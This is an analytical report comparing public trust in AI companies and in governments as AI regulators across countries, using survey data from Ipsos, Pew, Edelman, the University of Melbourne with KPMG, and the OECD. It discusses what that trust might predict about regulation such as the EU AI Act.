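# Public Trust in AI Companies Across Countries and Its Consequences for Regulation

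## What trust in AI companies means and what it might predict

Public trust in the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) varies widely between countries. In a 2026 Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents in China said they trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, compared with 26% in France. Governments also differ in how they regulate AI. The European Parliament approved a broad binding statute, the AI Act, in 2024, while Japan leaned towards softer rules for fear of stifling innovation too early (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*).

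Differences between countries in trust and in regulation may be related. People who distrust AI companies may ask for laws and get them. But laws could also affect trust, or governments could be regulating for other reasons. People can also distrust a company and still be content with its promises if the alternative is a government they trust even less. Surveys use "trust" for several different things, so telling these possibilities apart requires being clear about which meaning is intended.

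### Three things a person can trust

Trust usually has three parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* puts in the standard formula "A trusts B to do X." In the Ipsos question, A is an adult in China or France, B is "companies that use AI", and X is the protection of personal data. B includes a bank or supermarket chain that uses AI as well as the firm that trained the model. X doesn't cover whether the system is safe or whether anybody will lose a job because of it, so someone could answer yes to this question and no to almost every other question about AI companies.

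The trusted party, B, matters most for regulation. It can be the AI system itself, the company that built it, or the government that is supposed to regulate both. *Company trust* is the share of people who say they trust AI companies, on whatever question a survey asked. *Regulatory trust* is the share who trust a government, or the EU, to regulate AI well. Regulatory trust can also differ by regulator, so a 2025 study of 25 countries by Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, looked separately at trust in people's own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI.

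A person could reasonably trust or distrust an AI product, the company that makes it, and the government's ability to control that company, in any combination. Suppose a nurse in Lyon uses a chatbot to translate for a patient who speaks no French. She may trust the translation because she has compared dozens of them with an interpreter's, but still suspect the company of keeping the patient's words to train its next model. She may have great faith in the data protection authority's ability to stop the company, or think the authority is hopelessly slow. Her colleague might think that the translations are poor, that the company is honest about how poor they are, and that the government is useless.

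The mixtures matter because people can hold the same opinion of AI for opposite reasons. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) suggest that someone might favour AI because they trust their institutions to steer it responsibly, or because they think their officials are corrupt or incompetent and hope a machine would do better. They note that the survey data they use, from 24 countries, cannot distinguish between these reasons because nobody asked respondents whether they wanted AI to replace a particular institution.

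The three kinds of trust tend to go together. Bullock and colleagues measured all three among 1,099 US adults in 2023, and trust in government correlated with trust in AI companies at 0.50, where 1 would mean that the two always moved in step. They take this as a sign of two related but distinct attitudes. That seems right, but their measure of trust in government includes two questions about whether governments have the *power* to regulate AI. With only the question that asks directly about trust, the correlation with trust in companies rises to 0.68. Some people seem to be more trusting than others in general, and any study of the effects of trust in companies has to account for that.

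There is also a philosophical objection to putting AI systems on the list. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on a machine but cannot, strictly, trust it, because it has no emotional states and cannot be held responsible for what it does. The usual test is how people react to failure: they feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, but only disappointed when an alarm clock breaks. *The Legal Life of Trust* (Angel, 2026) adds the political concern that talk of trustworthy *systems* draws attention away from the corporations behind them and the power those corporations have over people who depend on them. People can still answer survey questions about trusting AI, but these objections are a reason to keep those questions separate from questions about companies, which can make and break promises.

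### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or organization being trusted. Polls measure only the attitude, so the Ipsos figure of 73% describes how people in China feel and doesn't measure how well companies there protect data.

Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*, sets out the four ways in which the two can combine. Maggetti has AI systems in mind, but the scheme carries over to companies without much trouble:

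| | The company is trustworthy | The company is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | Warranted trust | Unwarranted trust |
| **People distrust it** | Unwarranted distrust | Warranted distrust |

The French and the Chinese could therefore both be right, since they are partly judging different companies under different laws, though they could also both be wrong. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) notes that distrust can be reasonable even when the distrusted party has all the usual credentials. For example, a group that accredited experts have discriminated against has some reason to discount accreditation.

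More trust is therefore not always better. Maggetti, borrowing from research on public administration, recommends "watchful trust", meaning trust that comes with active oversight. A country where most people trust AI companies and nobody checks on those companies would score high in a survey of trust but might be in danger.

### Four forms of rule

A *general AI law* is a binding statute that covers AI across many sectors. The EU's AI Act is the best-known example. It bans some practices, such as untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet, and requires providers of "high-risk" systems to assess them against set requirements before putting them on the market.

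*Sector rules* are just as binding but cover only one industry or use. For instance, some local governments in the United States ban police from using facial recognition.

Under *co-regulation*, industry and public authorities write or enforce the rules together. Singapore's "regulatory sandboxes", in which the government lets companies try out AI services on a small scale, come close to this, though they are more a way of testing services than a set of rules.

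A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise by an AI company that no law requires it to make or keep. Many of the important ones come from *frontier labs*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A lab might promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or publish a document describing how its models should behave.

These forms of regulation overlap more than their definitions suggest. Laux and colleagues, writing about the AI Act while it was still a proposal, observed that it would let the developers of many high-risk systems choose between their own internal checks and an outside auditor, so a general law would include a fair amount of self-policing. A government can also use several forms at once, and each can be strict or mild. So people who tell a pollster that they want AI regulated have not said whether they want a statute or supervised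 commitments from companies. Bullock and colleagues avoid some of this vagueness by asking separately about slowing AI development and about banning certain kinds of AI.

### Accepting a rule and deserving acceptance

Whether people would tolerate company promises in place of law is a question about legitimacy, a word with two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the descriptive sense to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a system of rule is legitimate if those who live under it believe in it. In the normative sense, rule is legitimate if it meets some standard of justification, whatever people believe. *Public legitimacy* is descriptive. It means that the people affected by an arrangement accept it as a rightful way to govern. Surveys cannot settle whether the arrangement deserves that acceptance. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) makes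 much the same distinction and argues that rule by automated systems needs both kinds of legitimacy to last.

The political theorist David Beetham proposed a position in between. He argued that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's own beliefs, which requires more than their believing it is legitimate. If the public accepts a company's safety promises because it assumes that an inspector checks them, but there is no inspector, the company's power passes Weber's test but not Beetham's. This could happen with voluntary commitments, since few people have the time to find out who, if anyone, verifies them.

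Legitimacy also differs from trust. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) examines Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Such a board can make those decisions fairer and better reasoned, but it cannot justify Meta having so much power over public speech, because no political community gave Meta that power. Similarly, a person might fully expect a frontier lab to keep its word and still object to the lab deciding how much risk everyone else runs. Abiri's remedies are co-regulation and binding law. High trust in AI companies is therefore weak evidence that people would accept promises instead of statutes, and researchers need to ask them about that directly.

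### Four predictions

**Distrust of AI companies raises demand for law.** People see more need for an outsider to control a company when they expect it to cut corners than when they trust it. Economists have made a similar argument about regulating business in general, and Bullock and colleagues cite studies of the fossil fuel industry that fit it. The prediction would be supported if, among people equally afraid of AI, those who trust AI companies less want binding rules more. An experiment that lowered trust and thereby raised demand for rules would be stronger evidence. The prediction would be weakened if the difference disappeared after accounting for fear of AI, or if distrustful people also gave up on law because they expected the companies to write it.

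**Trust in government raises support for law.** People have little reason to support a rule if they expect the regulator to handle it badly. They accept environmental taxes more readily when they trust the government that collects them, and the same may be true of AI regulation. Among people who trust companies equally, those who trust government more should support law more. The prediction fails if their support is the same or lower. A comparison that ignores trust in companies could mislead, because people who trust government also tend to trust companies, and trust in companies would lower their support for law. For whole countries, a useful measure is the *trust gap*, which is regulatory trust (or confidence in government) minus company trust.

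**Governments legislate for reasons largely independent of opinion.** They may want to attract investment, or to set standards before a rival does. Bullock and colleagues largely assume the opposite, calling public opinion a "well-established antecedent to policy-making". Laws whose timing and content follow from industrial policy or older legal traditions would support the prediction, as would countries with trusting publics that legislate as readily as distrustful ones. Bills that lawmakers changed because opinion had moved would count against it, as would a steady match between low company trust and strict law among otherwise similar countries. The EU is a mixed case. Laux and colleagues recount that the European Commission named lack of trust as a main obstacle to the wider use of AI, and proposed the AI Act partly to promote that use. Opinion clearly mattered to the Commission, but at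 least partly as a barrier to uptake that law might remove, which is different from responding to a public demand. This prediction is compatible with the first two, since people can want a law and not get it.

**Law, once in force, raises trust.** Knowles and Richards make this argument in *The Sanction of Authority* (2021). Ordinary people cannot inspect the AI systems that affect them and often do not know they are dealing with one, so they instead judge whether there are rules and whether anyone visibly punishes those who break them. Laux and colleagues are more doubtful. They argue that law can force companies to become more trustworthy through audits and penalties, but that trust rises only if people notice, and that the effort can backfire. When Britain required annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, the openness seems only to have increased mistrust of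 scientists and drug companies. Abiri favours regulation but concedes that law "cannot manufacture trust".

The best evidence for this last prediction would be that trust rises after enforcement begins, rises more than in similar countries without such a law, and rises most among people who have heard of the law. Flat or falling trust would count against the prediction, as would a rise that began before the law took effect. The rise must also be in trust in the companies, which Knowles and Richards distinguish from trust in the regulatory system. A person who thinks a company behaves well only because an inspector is watching is relying on the company more than trusting it, but would probably still tell a survey that they trust it. If the prediction is true, the first one becomes harder to test. Distrust could lead to a strict law that then restores trust, so a survey taken some years later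 would show ordinary levels of trust in a country with a strict law.

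## How many people trust AI companies, country by country

Trust in AI companies is highest in China, India and several countries in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia. It is lowest in some rich countries, including France, Canada, Japan and New Zealand. Three large survey programmes broadly agree on this, although one asks about big technology companies, one about the technology industry, and one about any company that uses AI. However, the levels of trust they report differ widely. Only about a quarter of Canadian adults express trust on Ipsos's question about personal data, while almost two-thirds of people in rich countries do on a broader question from the University of Melbourne and KPMG.

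### Big technology companies

The Melbourne and KPMG study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), has the widest coverage, with 48,340 adults in 47 countries and just over 1,000 people in each. The survey ran online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, partly funded the work and advised on it, but the university team did the research independently. In most countries the team matched its sample to national statistics on age, gender and region, although half of all respondents had a university education, well above the share in many of these countries.

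The team sorts countries by the International Monetary Fund's classification, which gives 30 advanced economies and 17 emerging ones. The emerging group includes wealthier countries such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Poland and Hungary, as well as India, Egypt and Nigeria.

In emerging economies, 84% of respondents said they had moderate or high confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public's best interests, compared with 64% in advanced economies. The figure was over 90% in China, Nigeria, India, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, and lowest in New Zealand, at 46%.

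Counting "moderate" confidence raises all of these numbers. Someone who thinks Google is about as public-spirited as any other large firm could report moderate confidence and still want the government to inspect it. So many of the 64% could want strict rules, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people in rich countries have no trust in the companies.

People in both groups of countries had high confidence in universities, research institutions and healthcare institutions to develop and use AI. The lower confidence in rich countries therefore applies more to businesses than to AI developers in general. Gillespie and colleagues report that the differences between advanced and emerging economies remain after accounting for respondents' age and education.

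### The technology industry and its AI firms

Edelman, a public relations firm, has surveyed trust annually for 26 years. For *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026), it questioned 33,938 people online in 28 countries in October and November 2025. Respondents used a nine-point scale to rate how much they trusted businesses in each industry "to do what is right", and anyone who chose one of the top four points counts as trusting.

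Across the 28 countries, 73% trusted technology businesses, which put technology level with education as the most trusted industry. Trust in technology had fallen three points in a year, but this may have had little to do with AI, since trust also fell by three points for hotels and by two for healthcare and education. Social media was the only industry to gain trust, although trust in business as a whole rose two points over the same year, to 64%.

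The differences between countries are much larger than the change over time. Jones (2026), in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, reports from Edelman's data that trust in technology companies was around 30 points lower in the United States than in China, one of the few countries where it had risen. The gap was even larger for AI companies. In the German edition of Edelman's *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026), no industry scored above 64%, so trust in technology businesses in Germany was at least nine points below the global figure.

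Edelman asked the industry question of only about 300 to 375 people in each country, so the margin of error is roughly seven points either way. These samples are too small to rank countries with similar scores, or to read much into a three-point change in any one country. But a 30-point difference between China and the United States is large enough to rely on.

Trust in technology companies is also different from trust in AI companies. Fudzilla's *AI firms lose trust* (March 2024) reported Edelman figures showing that trust in AI companies had dropped over five years from 61% to 53% globally and from 50% to 35% in the United States. These figures are old, but they are far below any worldwide score for the technology industry in the newer survey. The technology industry also includes firms people may not distrust, such as those that make phones and printers, so surveys about it probably overstate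 trust in the firms that build AI.

### Companies from home and from abroad

Edelman also asks people how much they trust global companies from particular countries, including their own. In every country for which it gives figures, people trust their own country's companies more than foreign ones, but the size of the gap varies widely.

| Respondents in | Trust companies from their own country (%) | Trust foreign companies, average (%) | Difference (points) |
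|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 75 | 44 | 31 |
| Germany | 63 | 34 | 29 |
| Japan | 58 | 29 | 29 |
| Singapore | 80 | 52 | 28 |
| South Korea | 64 | 36 | 28 |
| United Kingdom | 68 | 43 | 25 |
| Malaysia | 77 | 59 | 18 |
| China | 90 | 73 | 17 |
| United States | 60 | 44 | 16 |
| India | 89 | 74 | 15 |
| Thailand | 74 | 60 | 14 |
| Mexico | 66 | 55 | 11 |
| Brazil | 60 | 53 | 7 |

Most frontier labs are American or Chinese, so when a pollster asks about AI companies, American and Chinese respondents can think of domestic firms, while Canadians and Germans will mostly be thinking of foreign ones.

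Some of the gap in trust between China and countries like Canada may come from where the AI labs are. Canadians trust Canadian companies 15 points less than Chinese people trust Chinese ones, and they trust foreign companies 29 points less than Chinese people do. But the gap is 46 points if Canadians are judging foreign companies while Chinese people are judging their own. The table covers global companies of every kind, and the samples are again small, so the 46-point figure can't be applied directly to AI.

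It can't be most of the explanation, though, because people in China trust *foreign* companies (73%) more than people in Germany, Japan, Britain or the United States trust their own. Edelman's *Top 10 Findings* (2026) describes the larger differences between domestic and foreign trust in Canada, Germany, Japan and Britain as a sign of stronger "net nationalist trust" than in China or the United States. The arithmetic is right, but the description could mislead. The difference is modest in China because people there trust companies from nearly everywhere, and their trust in Chinese companies is the highest figure in the table.

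Having AI labs in their own country does not seem to be enough to make people trust AI companies. The United States has more frontier labs than any other country, and 60% of Americans trust American companies in general, but trust in AI companies there was 35% in 2024.

People abroad trust companies from the United States and China, where most of the leading AI models are made, less than companies from Japan, Canada or Germany. According to Edelman, 52% of people outside the United States trust American companies, and 44% of people outside China trust Chinese ones. The equivalent figures are 66% for Japanese companies and 65% for Canadian and German ones.

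The reason people distrust AI companies matters for regulation, as well as how much they distrust them. A German who distrusts AI companies because they cut corners has a reason to want strict law, while one who distrusts them because they are American may want a German competitor or rules that apply mainly to foreign firms. Both would give the same answer to a question about trust in AI companies.

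### Companies that hold personal data

The Ipsos AI Monitor measures a narrower kind of trust. For its 2026 edition, Ipsos asked 23,532 people in 32 countries in March and April whether they trusted that "companies that use artificial intelligence will protect my personal data". The table shows the highest and lowest results and those of two countries from the middle, alongside two figures from Edelman's survey, taken a few months earlier: the share of people who trust business to do what is right, and the share who think the next generation in their country will be better off.

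| Country | Trust companies that use AI to protect their data (Ipsos, %) | Trust business (Edelman, %) | Expect the next generation to be better off (Edelman, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 74 | 82 | 53 |
| China | 73 | 83 | 56 |
| Thailand | 69 | 70 | 36 |
| Italy | 61 | 59 | 8 |
| South Korea | 36 | 49 | 23 |
| Japan | 30 | 47 | 14 |
| Canada | 27 | 53 | 16 |
| France | 26 | 52 | 6 |

The low scores here are below any in the Melbourne and KPMG study. Part of the reason must be that this survey asked about protecting personal data, which companies have often failed to do. The Melbourne and KPMG study required only moderate confidence that a firm will act in the public interest, which is an easier standard to meet.

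Edelman found that three-quarters of Canadians trust Canadian companies to do what is right and 44% trust foreign ones, but Ipsos found that only 27% trust companies that use AI with their personal data. The Ipsos figure is lower than Edelman's results would suggest even if every respondent had a foreign company in mind, so something about AI or personal data seems to lower trust further. The Ipsos question can't separate the two because it doesn't ask about companies that hold personal data without using AI.

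People's view of the products can improve in the meantime. The share who think AI products and services bring more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which compiles earlier rounds of the Ipsos poll. Edelman's three-point fall for technology companies covers roughly the following year, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

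The pattern across countries changes again when pollsters ask about named brands. *AI Trust Report 2026*, from the polling firm Morning Consult, puts average net trust at around +50 in Africa, South America and Asia, and concludes that distrust is almost entirely concentrated in rich English-speaking countries. New Zealand's last place in the Melbourne and KPMG study and Canada's position in the Ipsos poll fit that description, but France and Japan are exceptions.

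Trust in Japan may be low but rising. Morning Consult reports that ChatGPT and Gemini each increased their share of Japanese users by 15.5 points in a year, and that trust rose along with use. A question about brands also favours products that people have chosen for themselves, whereas the Ipsos question covers every company that uses AI.

### Income

Most of the countries where people trust AI companies are poorer than the countries where people distrust them. Within countries, however, people with more money tend to trust AI companies more. This is evidence against the idea that having less money makes people more trusting, perhaps because they have more to gain.

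Edelman averages trust in business, government, media and non-governmental organisations into a single index. Across its 28 countries, the index is 65 among the richest quarter of respondents and 50 among the poorest quarter. The gap is wider in the United States, at 62 and 33, and narrower in China, at 85 and 73. These figures are about institutions in general, and people might feel differently about AI companies, but they are some evidence against the idea that being poor makes people trusting.

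A separate Edelman poll on AI, published in November 2025, asked people in Brazil, China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States which of two futures was more likely. In one, generative AI would leave "people like me" behind and bring them no real advantages.

| Country | Expect to be left behind, lowest incomes (%) | Expect to be left behind, middle incomes (%) | Expect to be left behind, highest incomes (%) |
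|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 71 | 60 | 38 |
| United States | 65 | 50 | 47 |
| Germany | 59 | 50 | 40 |
| China | 36 | 25 | 21 |
| Brazil | 33 | 35 | 22 |

In most of these countries, the fear of being left behind rises as income falls. But the richest quarter of Americans, Germans and Britons are all more likely to expect to be left behind than the poorest quarter of Chinese or Brazilians. Personal income matters, but less than which country a person lives in. Chinese respondents' lower incomes don't explain why the public in China is more hopeful about AI than the public in Britain.

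### Expected benefit

Whether people expect to gain from AI may better explain the differences in trust between countries. In his comments on the five-country poll, Richard Edelman (2025), the head of the firm, pointed to unease about AI's effect on jobs and to consumers' poor understanding of how it benefits them. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in emerging economies were more likely to expect benefits from AI and to say they had already benefited. Use was also higher in emerging economies, where 80% of people used AI tools at least every few months, compared with 58% in advanced economies.

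General optimism follows a similar pattern. More than half of Indian and Chinese respondents in Edelman's survey thought the next generation would be better off, compared with 16% in Canada and 6% in France. People who have seen wages rise as new technology arrived have more reason to give the companies behind it the benefit of the doubt than people whose wages have been flat for twenty years.

The causation could also run in reverse, because people who already trust the companies will expect them to share the gains and so will report a higher expected benefit. Surveys taken at a single moment can't rule this out.

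Brazil would be a useful place to test whether trust in AI companies depends on expected benefit. Gillespie and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2024, the share of Brazilians who thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks fell from 71% to 44%, while the share who felt worried rose from half to three-quarters. If trust depends on expected benefit, it should have dropped sharply as well. Trust in Brazilian business as a whole rose by five points in the year to late 2025, so a drop in trust in AI companies would be fairly easy to distinguish from a general loss of trust in business.

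### Trust in institutions generally

Trust in companies that use AI also goes with trust in business in general. Of the eight countries in the Ipsos table, the three that most trust companies using AI are also the three that most trust business, and Italy ranks fourth on both. Similarly, Bullock and colleagues found that individual Americans who trusted government more also tended to trust AI companies more.

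This is useful, but it doesn't explain why trust in business is so high in China and India. Jones points to China's tight control of information and limits on the press. People who rarely read about corporate scandals may well think better of corporations, and some may be reluctant to criticise them to a stranger. But India is level with China on the Ipsos question and within a point of it on trust in business, even though it has competitive elections and a far less controlled press. Censorship may explain part of the Chinese figure, but it can't be what high-trust countries have in common.

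### Countries that do not fit

Italy and South Korea are both advanced economies with almost the same rate of AI use, 60% and 61% in the Melbourne and KPMG study. On the Ipsos question they are 25 points apart, with Italy at 61% and South Korea at 36%.

Expected benefit makes Italy's high score harder to explain. Only 8% of Italians think the next generation will be better off, among the lowest shares in Edelman's survey, compared with 23% of South Koreans. Trust in business is at least higher in Italy (59%) than in South Korea (49%), as Italy's score would suggest. But Italians trust business only seven points more than the French do, while they are 35 points ahead on the Ipsos question. The law doesn't explain that difference either, since both countries are under the EU's data protection regulation. None of these measures explains Italy's high score, and it would be worth seeing whether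 it lasts for several years before building a theory on it.

Some other rich countries are milder exceptions. Gillespie and colleagues single out Norway, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Latvia as advanced economies with comparatively high use of AI and comparatively positive attitudes towards it. Hungary and Romania, which they class as emerging, use AI much less than the rest of their group. Dividing countries into advanced and emerging economies therefore summarizes the averages fairly but is a poor way to predict the results for any particular country.

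South Korea's result is easier to explain than Italy's, because the distrust there extends well beyond AI. Edelman asks employees whether they trust their own employer, which is usually the institution people trust most. Only 48% do in South Korea, compared with a clear majority in each of the other 27 countries. A low score for AI companies there may therefore reflect South Koreans' views of companies as much as their views of AI.

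## How many people trust governments to regulate AI

About half of adults trust their own government to regulate AI, but the share ranges from nearly nine in ten in India to about two in ten in Greece. In some rich countries, including Germany and Canada, people are wary of AI companies but most trust their own country to regulate AI. Italy shows the opposite pattern. Surveys differ on whether people trust governments or companies more overall, probably because they ask different questions.

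### Trust in people's own country

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of nearly 32,000 adults in 25 countries, conducted between January and April 2025. Pew interviewed people by phone in 13 countries, most of them rich, and face to face in ten others, including India, Brazil and Nigeria. In Australia and the United States, it used randomly recruited panels. The survey therefore reached many people who are rarely online. Most of the figures on trust in companies come from web surveys, which tend to miss these people.

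Pew asked people how much they trusted their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". They could answer a lot, some, not too much, none or not sure, and Pew counts the first two answers as trust. Across the countries surveyed, a median of 55% trusted their country to do this and 32% did not.

| Country | Trust own country to regulate AI (%) | Do not trust it (%) | Not sure (%) |
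|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89 | 4 | 3 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 16 | 10 |
| Israel | 72 | 19 | 7 |
| Germany | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Netherlands | 68 | 21 | 11 |
| United States | 44 | 47 | 9 |
| Japan | 41 | 39 | 21 |
| Italy | 37 | 48 | 15 |
| Brazil | 36 | 45 | 19 |
| Argentina | 33 | 43 | 23 |
| Greece | 22 | 73 | 5 |

Greece is the only country of the 25 where a majority distrusts its own regulators. In the United States, Italy, Brazil and Argentina, distrust is also more common than trust, but it falls short of half because many people are unsure.

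Most of the trust is mild. In Germany, 70% of people have at least some trust, but only 22% have a lot, and in the US only 8% do. India is the only country where most people (71%) say they have a lot of trust. Israel is second at 39%.

People in emerging economies tend to trust AI companies more than people in rich countries do, but they do not consistently have more trust in their governments to regulate AI. Germany, the Netherlands, Australia and Canada all score above Mexico, Nigeria, Brazil and Argentina on trust in government regulation.

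India's figure is better read as confidence in the country, or in its government, than as a judgment of AI policy. In the same survey, 35% of Indians had heard nothing about AI, and another 19% did not answer when asked how much they had heard. So at least a third of those who trust India to regulate AI can have had little idea what it would be regulating. Answers elsewhere must also reflect such general confidence, though to a lesser degree, since few people anywhere could describe their country's AI rules.

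Trusting a government to regulate AI is also different from being satisfied with its current rules, since someone can believe that the government would regulate AI well but hasn't started to. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, which summarizes the Melbourne and KPMG survey, reports that only 43% of people think their country's existing AI laws are sufficient.

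### Party and worry

Trust in a country to regulate AI partly reflects trust in whoever is in office. In most of the countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI. Pew surveyed the United States in March 2025, two months into Donald Trump's second term, and found that 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners.

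A change of government could therefore shift these figures substantially even if AI law stays the same, so one year's figure is an unreliable predictor of support for a law that may take several years to pass.

The low American figure likely reflects Americans' distrust of their government about most things. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*, the United States would rank 31st of 39 countries on trust in the national government. Party doesn't account for the low figure, because even Republicans, with their own president in office, only just reached the level of the median country.

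People can also distrust a regulator for opposite reasons, either because they expect it to stifle a useful technology or because they expect it to let companies do as they like. In a 2025 survey by the Civic Health and Institutions Project, which Stanford HAI includes in its latest AI Index, 41% of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and the rest were unsure. Americans who distrust the government to regulate AI therefore seem more likely to expect too little regulation than too much.

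In 19 of the countries Pew surveyed, people who were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were more concerned than excited. The difference is largest in Greece, where 51% of the more excited group and 16% of the more concerned group trust their country to regulate AI. In Germany, the shares are 78% and 56%.

The people with the strongest reason to want AI rules tend to have the least confidence in the governments that would write them, which makes it hard to predict support for regulation from trust. Fear of AI should make a Greek respondent more likely to support regulation, but distrust of the Greek state should make them less likely to, and we can't tell from Pew's questions which effect is stronger.

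Across the 30 countries in Ipsos (2025), trust in government to regulate AI is almost unrelated to nervousness about AI. Japan has almost the lowest trust (32%) and the least nervousness (29%), while Singapore has the highest trust and 58% of people there are nervous. Ipsos suggests that low trust in government may explain why people in some countries, such as the United States, are so nervous about AI, but its figures offer little support for this as a general rule. Within Greece or Germany, people who distrust the regulator may still be more likely to worry about AI.

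### The EU, the United States and China as regulators

Pew asked the same question about the EU, the United States and China. A median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, while 34% did not. The median shares were 37% and 48% for the United States, and 27% and 60% for China.

| Respondents in | Own country (%) | EU (%) | United States (%) | China (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
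| Australia | 65 | 59 | 30 | 15 |
| Canada | 64 | 57 | 33 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 57 | 56 | 37 | 24 |
| South Korea | 55 | 53 | 58 | 21 |
| Kenya | 54 | 58 | 62 | 61 |
| Mexico | 50 | 35 | 24 | 38 |
| France | 47 | 47 | 21 | 17 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| Brazil | 36 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |

A country that imports its AI depends on two regulators. The government where the lab is based has the most direct control over how the company trains and tests a model, while the importing government can mostly set conditions for selling and using it. Since most frontier labs are American or Chinese, people in other countries have reason to care how well those two governments regulate them.

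In Canada, Australia and much of Europe, people do not expect the United States or China to regulate AI well. Canadians are about twice as likely to trust Canada as the United States to do so, and nearly four times as likely to trust Canada as China. Hearing that an American agency had checked a model would not reassure them much, so a national law appeals to them regardless of the model's quality. In 17 of the 24 countries outside the United States, more people trust their own country than trust the United States to regulate AI, although in Israel and Brazil the difference is only a percentage point or two.

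Kenya, Nigeria and Greece are the only countries where people trust all three foreign regulators more than their own. In Nigeria, 79% trust the United States, 79% trust China and 46% trust their own government. On this evidence, Nigerians might support their government if it simply accepted AI models approved elsewhere, whereas a Canadian government that did so would risk public opposition.

Importers could also copy EU law, and the EU's reputation would help more in some places than others. Majorities trust the EU to regulate AI in Australia, Canada, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia. Only 26% do in Brazil and 31% in Argentina, where another 34% are not sure. Brazilians have little trust in any of the four regulators Pew asked about, so copying any foreign model would add little trust there.

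The EU is partly responsible for regulating AI in its member states, through the AI Act. Germans trust the EU and their own country almost equally to regulate AI, and the French trust them equally. But Greeks trust the EU 16 points more than their own country, while Poles trust their own country nine points more than the EU. Greeks may therefore accept an EU law on AI more readily than one drafted by their own parliament. Trust in the EU also differs by political party. In Germany, 43% of supporters of Alternative for Germany, a right-wing populist party, trust the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of other Germans.

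When people say whether they trust a foreign power to regulate AI, they are probably judging the country as a whole more than its AI policy. Among Turks, 57% of those who like the United States trust it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who dislike it. In Australia, 53% of people on the political right trust the United States on AI, compared with 15% on the left. Both groups in each country are judging the same American policy. If their trust depends mostly on their overall view of the United States, a trade dispute or a war could change it even if American AI rules stayed the same.

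### Other surveys of regulatory trust

In March and April 2025, Ipsos put a similar statement to 23,216 adults under 75 in an online survey across 30 countries. It found that 54% trusted their government "to regulate AI responsibly", very close to Pew's median. Agreement was highest in three South-East Asian countries, Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%) and Malaysia (73%), and lowest in the United States (31%).

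The two surveys agree much less about individual countries. On Pew's question, 33% of Argentines trusted their country, but 61% trusted their government on Ipsos's. Ipsos's figures were lower than Pew's in Germany (49% versus 70%), Canada (40% versus 64%) and Hungary (33% versus 56%). These differences are far too large to be due to chance, and the surveys took place within months of each other. Both put India and Indonesia near the top and the United States and Japan well below the average, so those results look reliable. The surveys differ too much on Argentina to support firm conclusions about it.

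A newer survey suggests less trust in governments. In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, surveyed 33 of its member countries and five candidates for membership. The fieldwork in Canada ran from September to late October, about half a year after Pew's (OECD, 2026). Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how likely their national government was to regulate new technologies, such as AI, appropriately. OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026) reports that, across the member countries, 42% gave a score of 6 or more.

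This doesn't show that trust fell during 2025. The OECD's scale has a neutral midpoint, which people can choose instead of agreeing, and the two surveys cover different countries. Ipsos's 54% includes Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, which aren't OECD members. The OECD members in the Ipsos survey average about 49%.

The OECD survey is most useful for comparing AI with other problems. About half of respondents (51%) thought their government was ready to protect lives in a large emergency, and 41% expected proper support in an economic crisis. Only 38% were confident that their country would cut greenhouse gas emissions over the next ten years, and 34% that the government was balancing the interests of present and future generations. Regulating new technology, at 42%, is in the middle of this range. People appear to have modest expectations of their governments on most hard problems,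 and not especially low ones on AI.

### Governments compared with companies

The 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG provides the most direct comparison because it covered governments and companies in one question. Fewer respondents had at least moderate confidence in government than in big technology companies: 65% versus 84% in emerging economies, and 58% versus 64% in advanced ones. The trust gap (government minus companies) is therefore −19 points in emerging economies and −6 in advanced ones.

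In Ipsos's 2025 survey, by contrast, 54% trusted their government to regulate AI, while 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. Governments were ahead in 23 of the 30 countries, level in two and behind in five: India, South Africa, Italy, the United States and Hungary. Among those five, the difference was large only in Hungary, at 22 points.

These sources seem to disagree about whom people trust more, but this may be because they asked different questions. Melbourne and KPMG asked about developing and using AI in the public's best interests, which treats the government as another organisation that builds or runs AI systems. Ipsos asked about the government as a regulator. Someone can consistently think that Google makes better software than the tax office and that the state should oversee Google.

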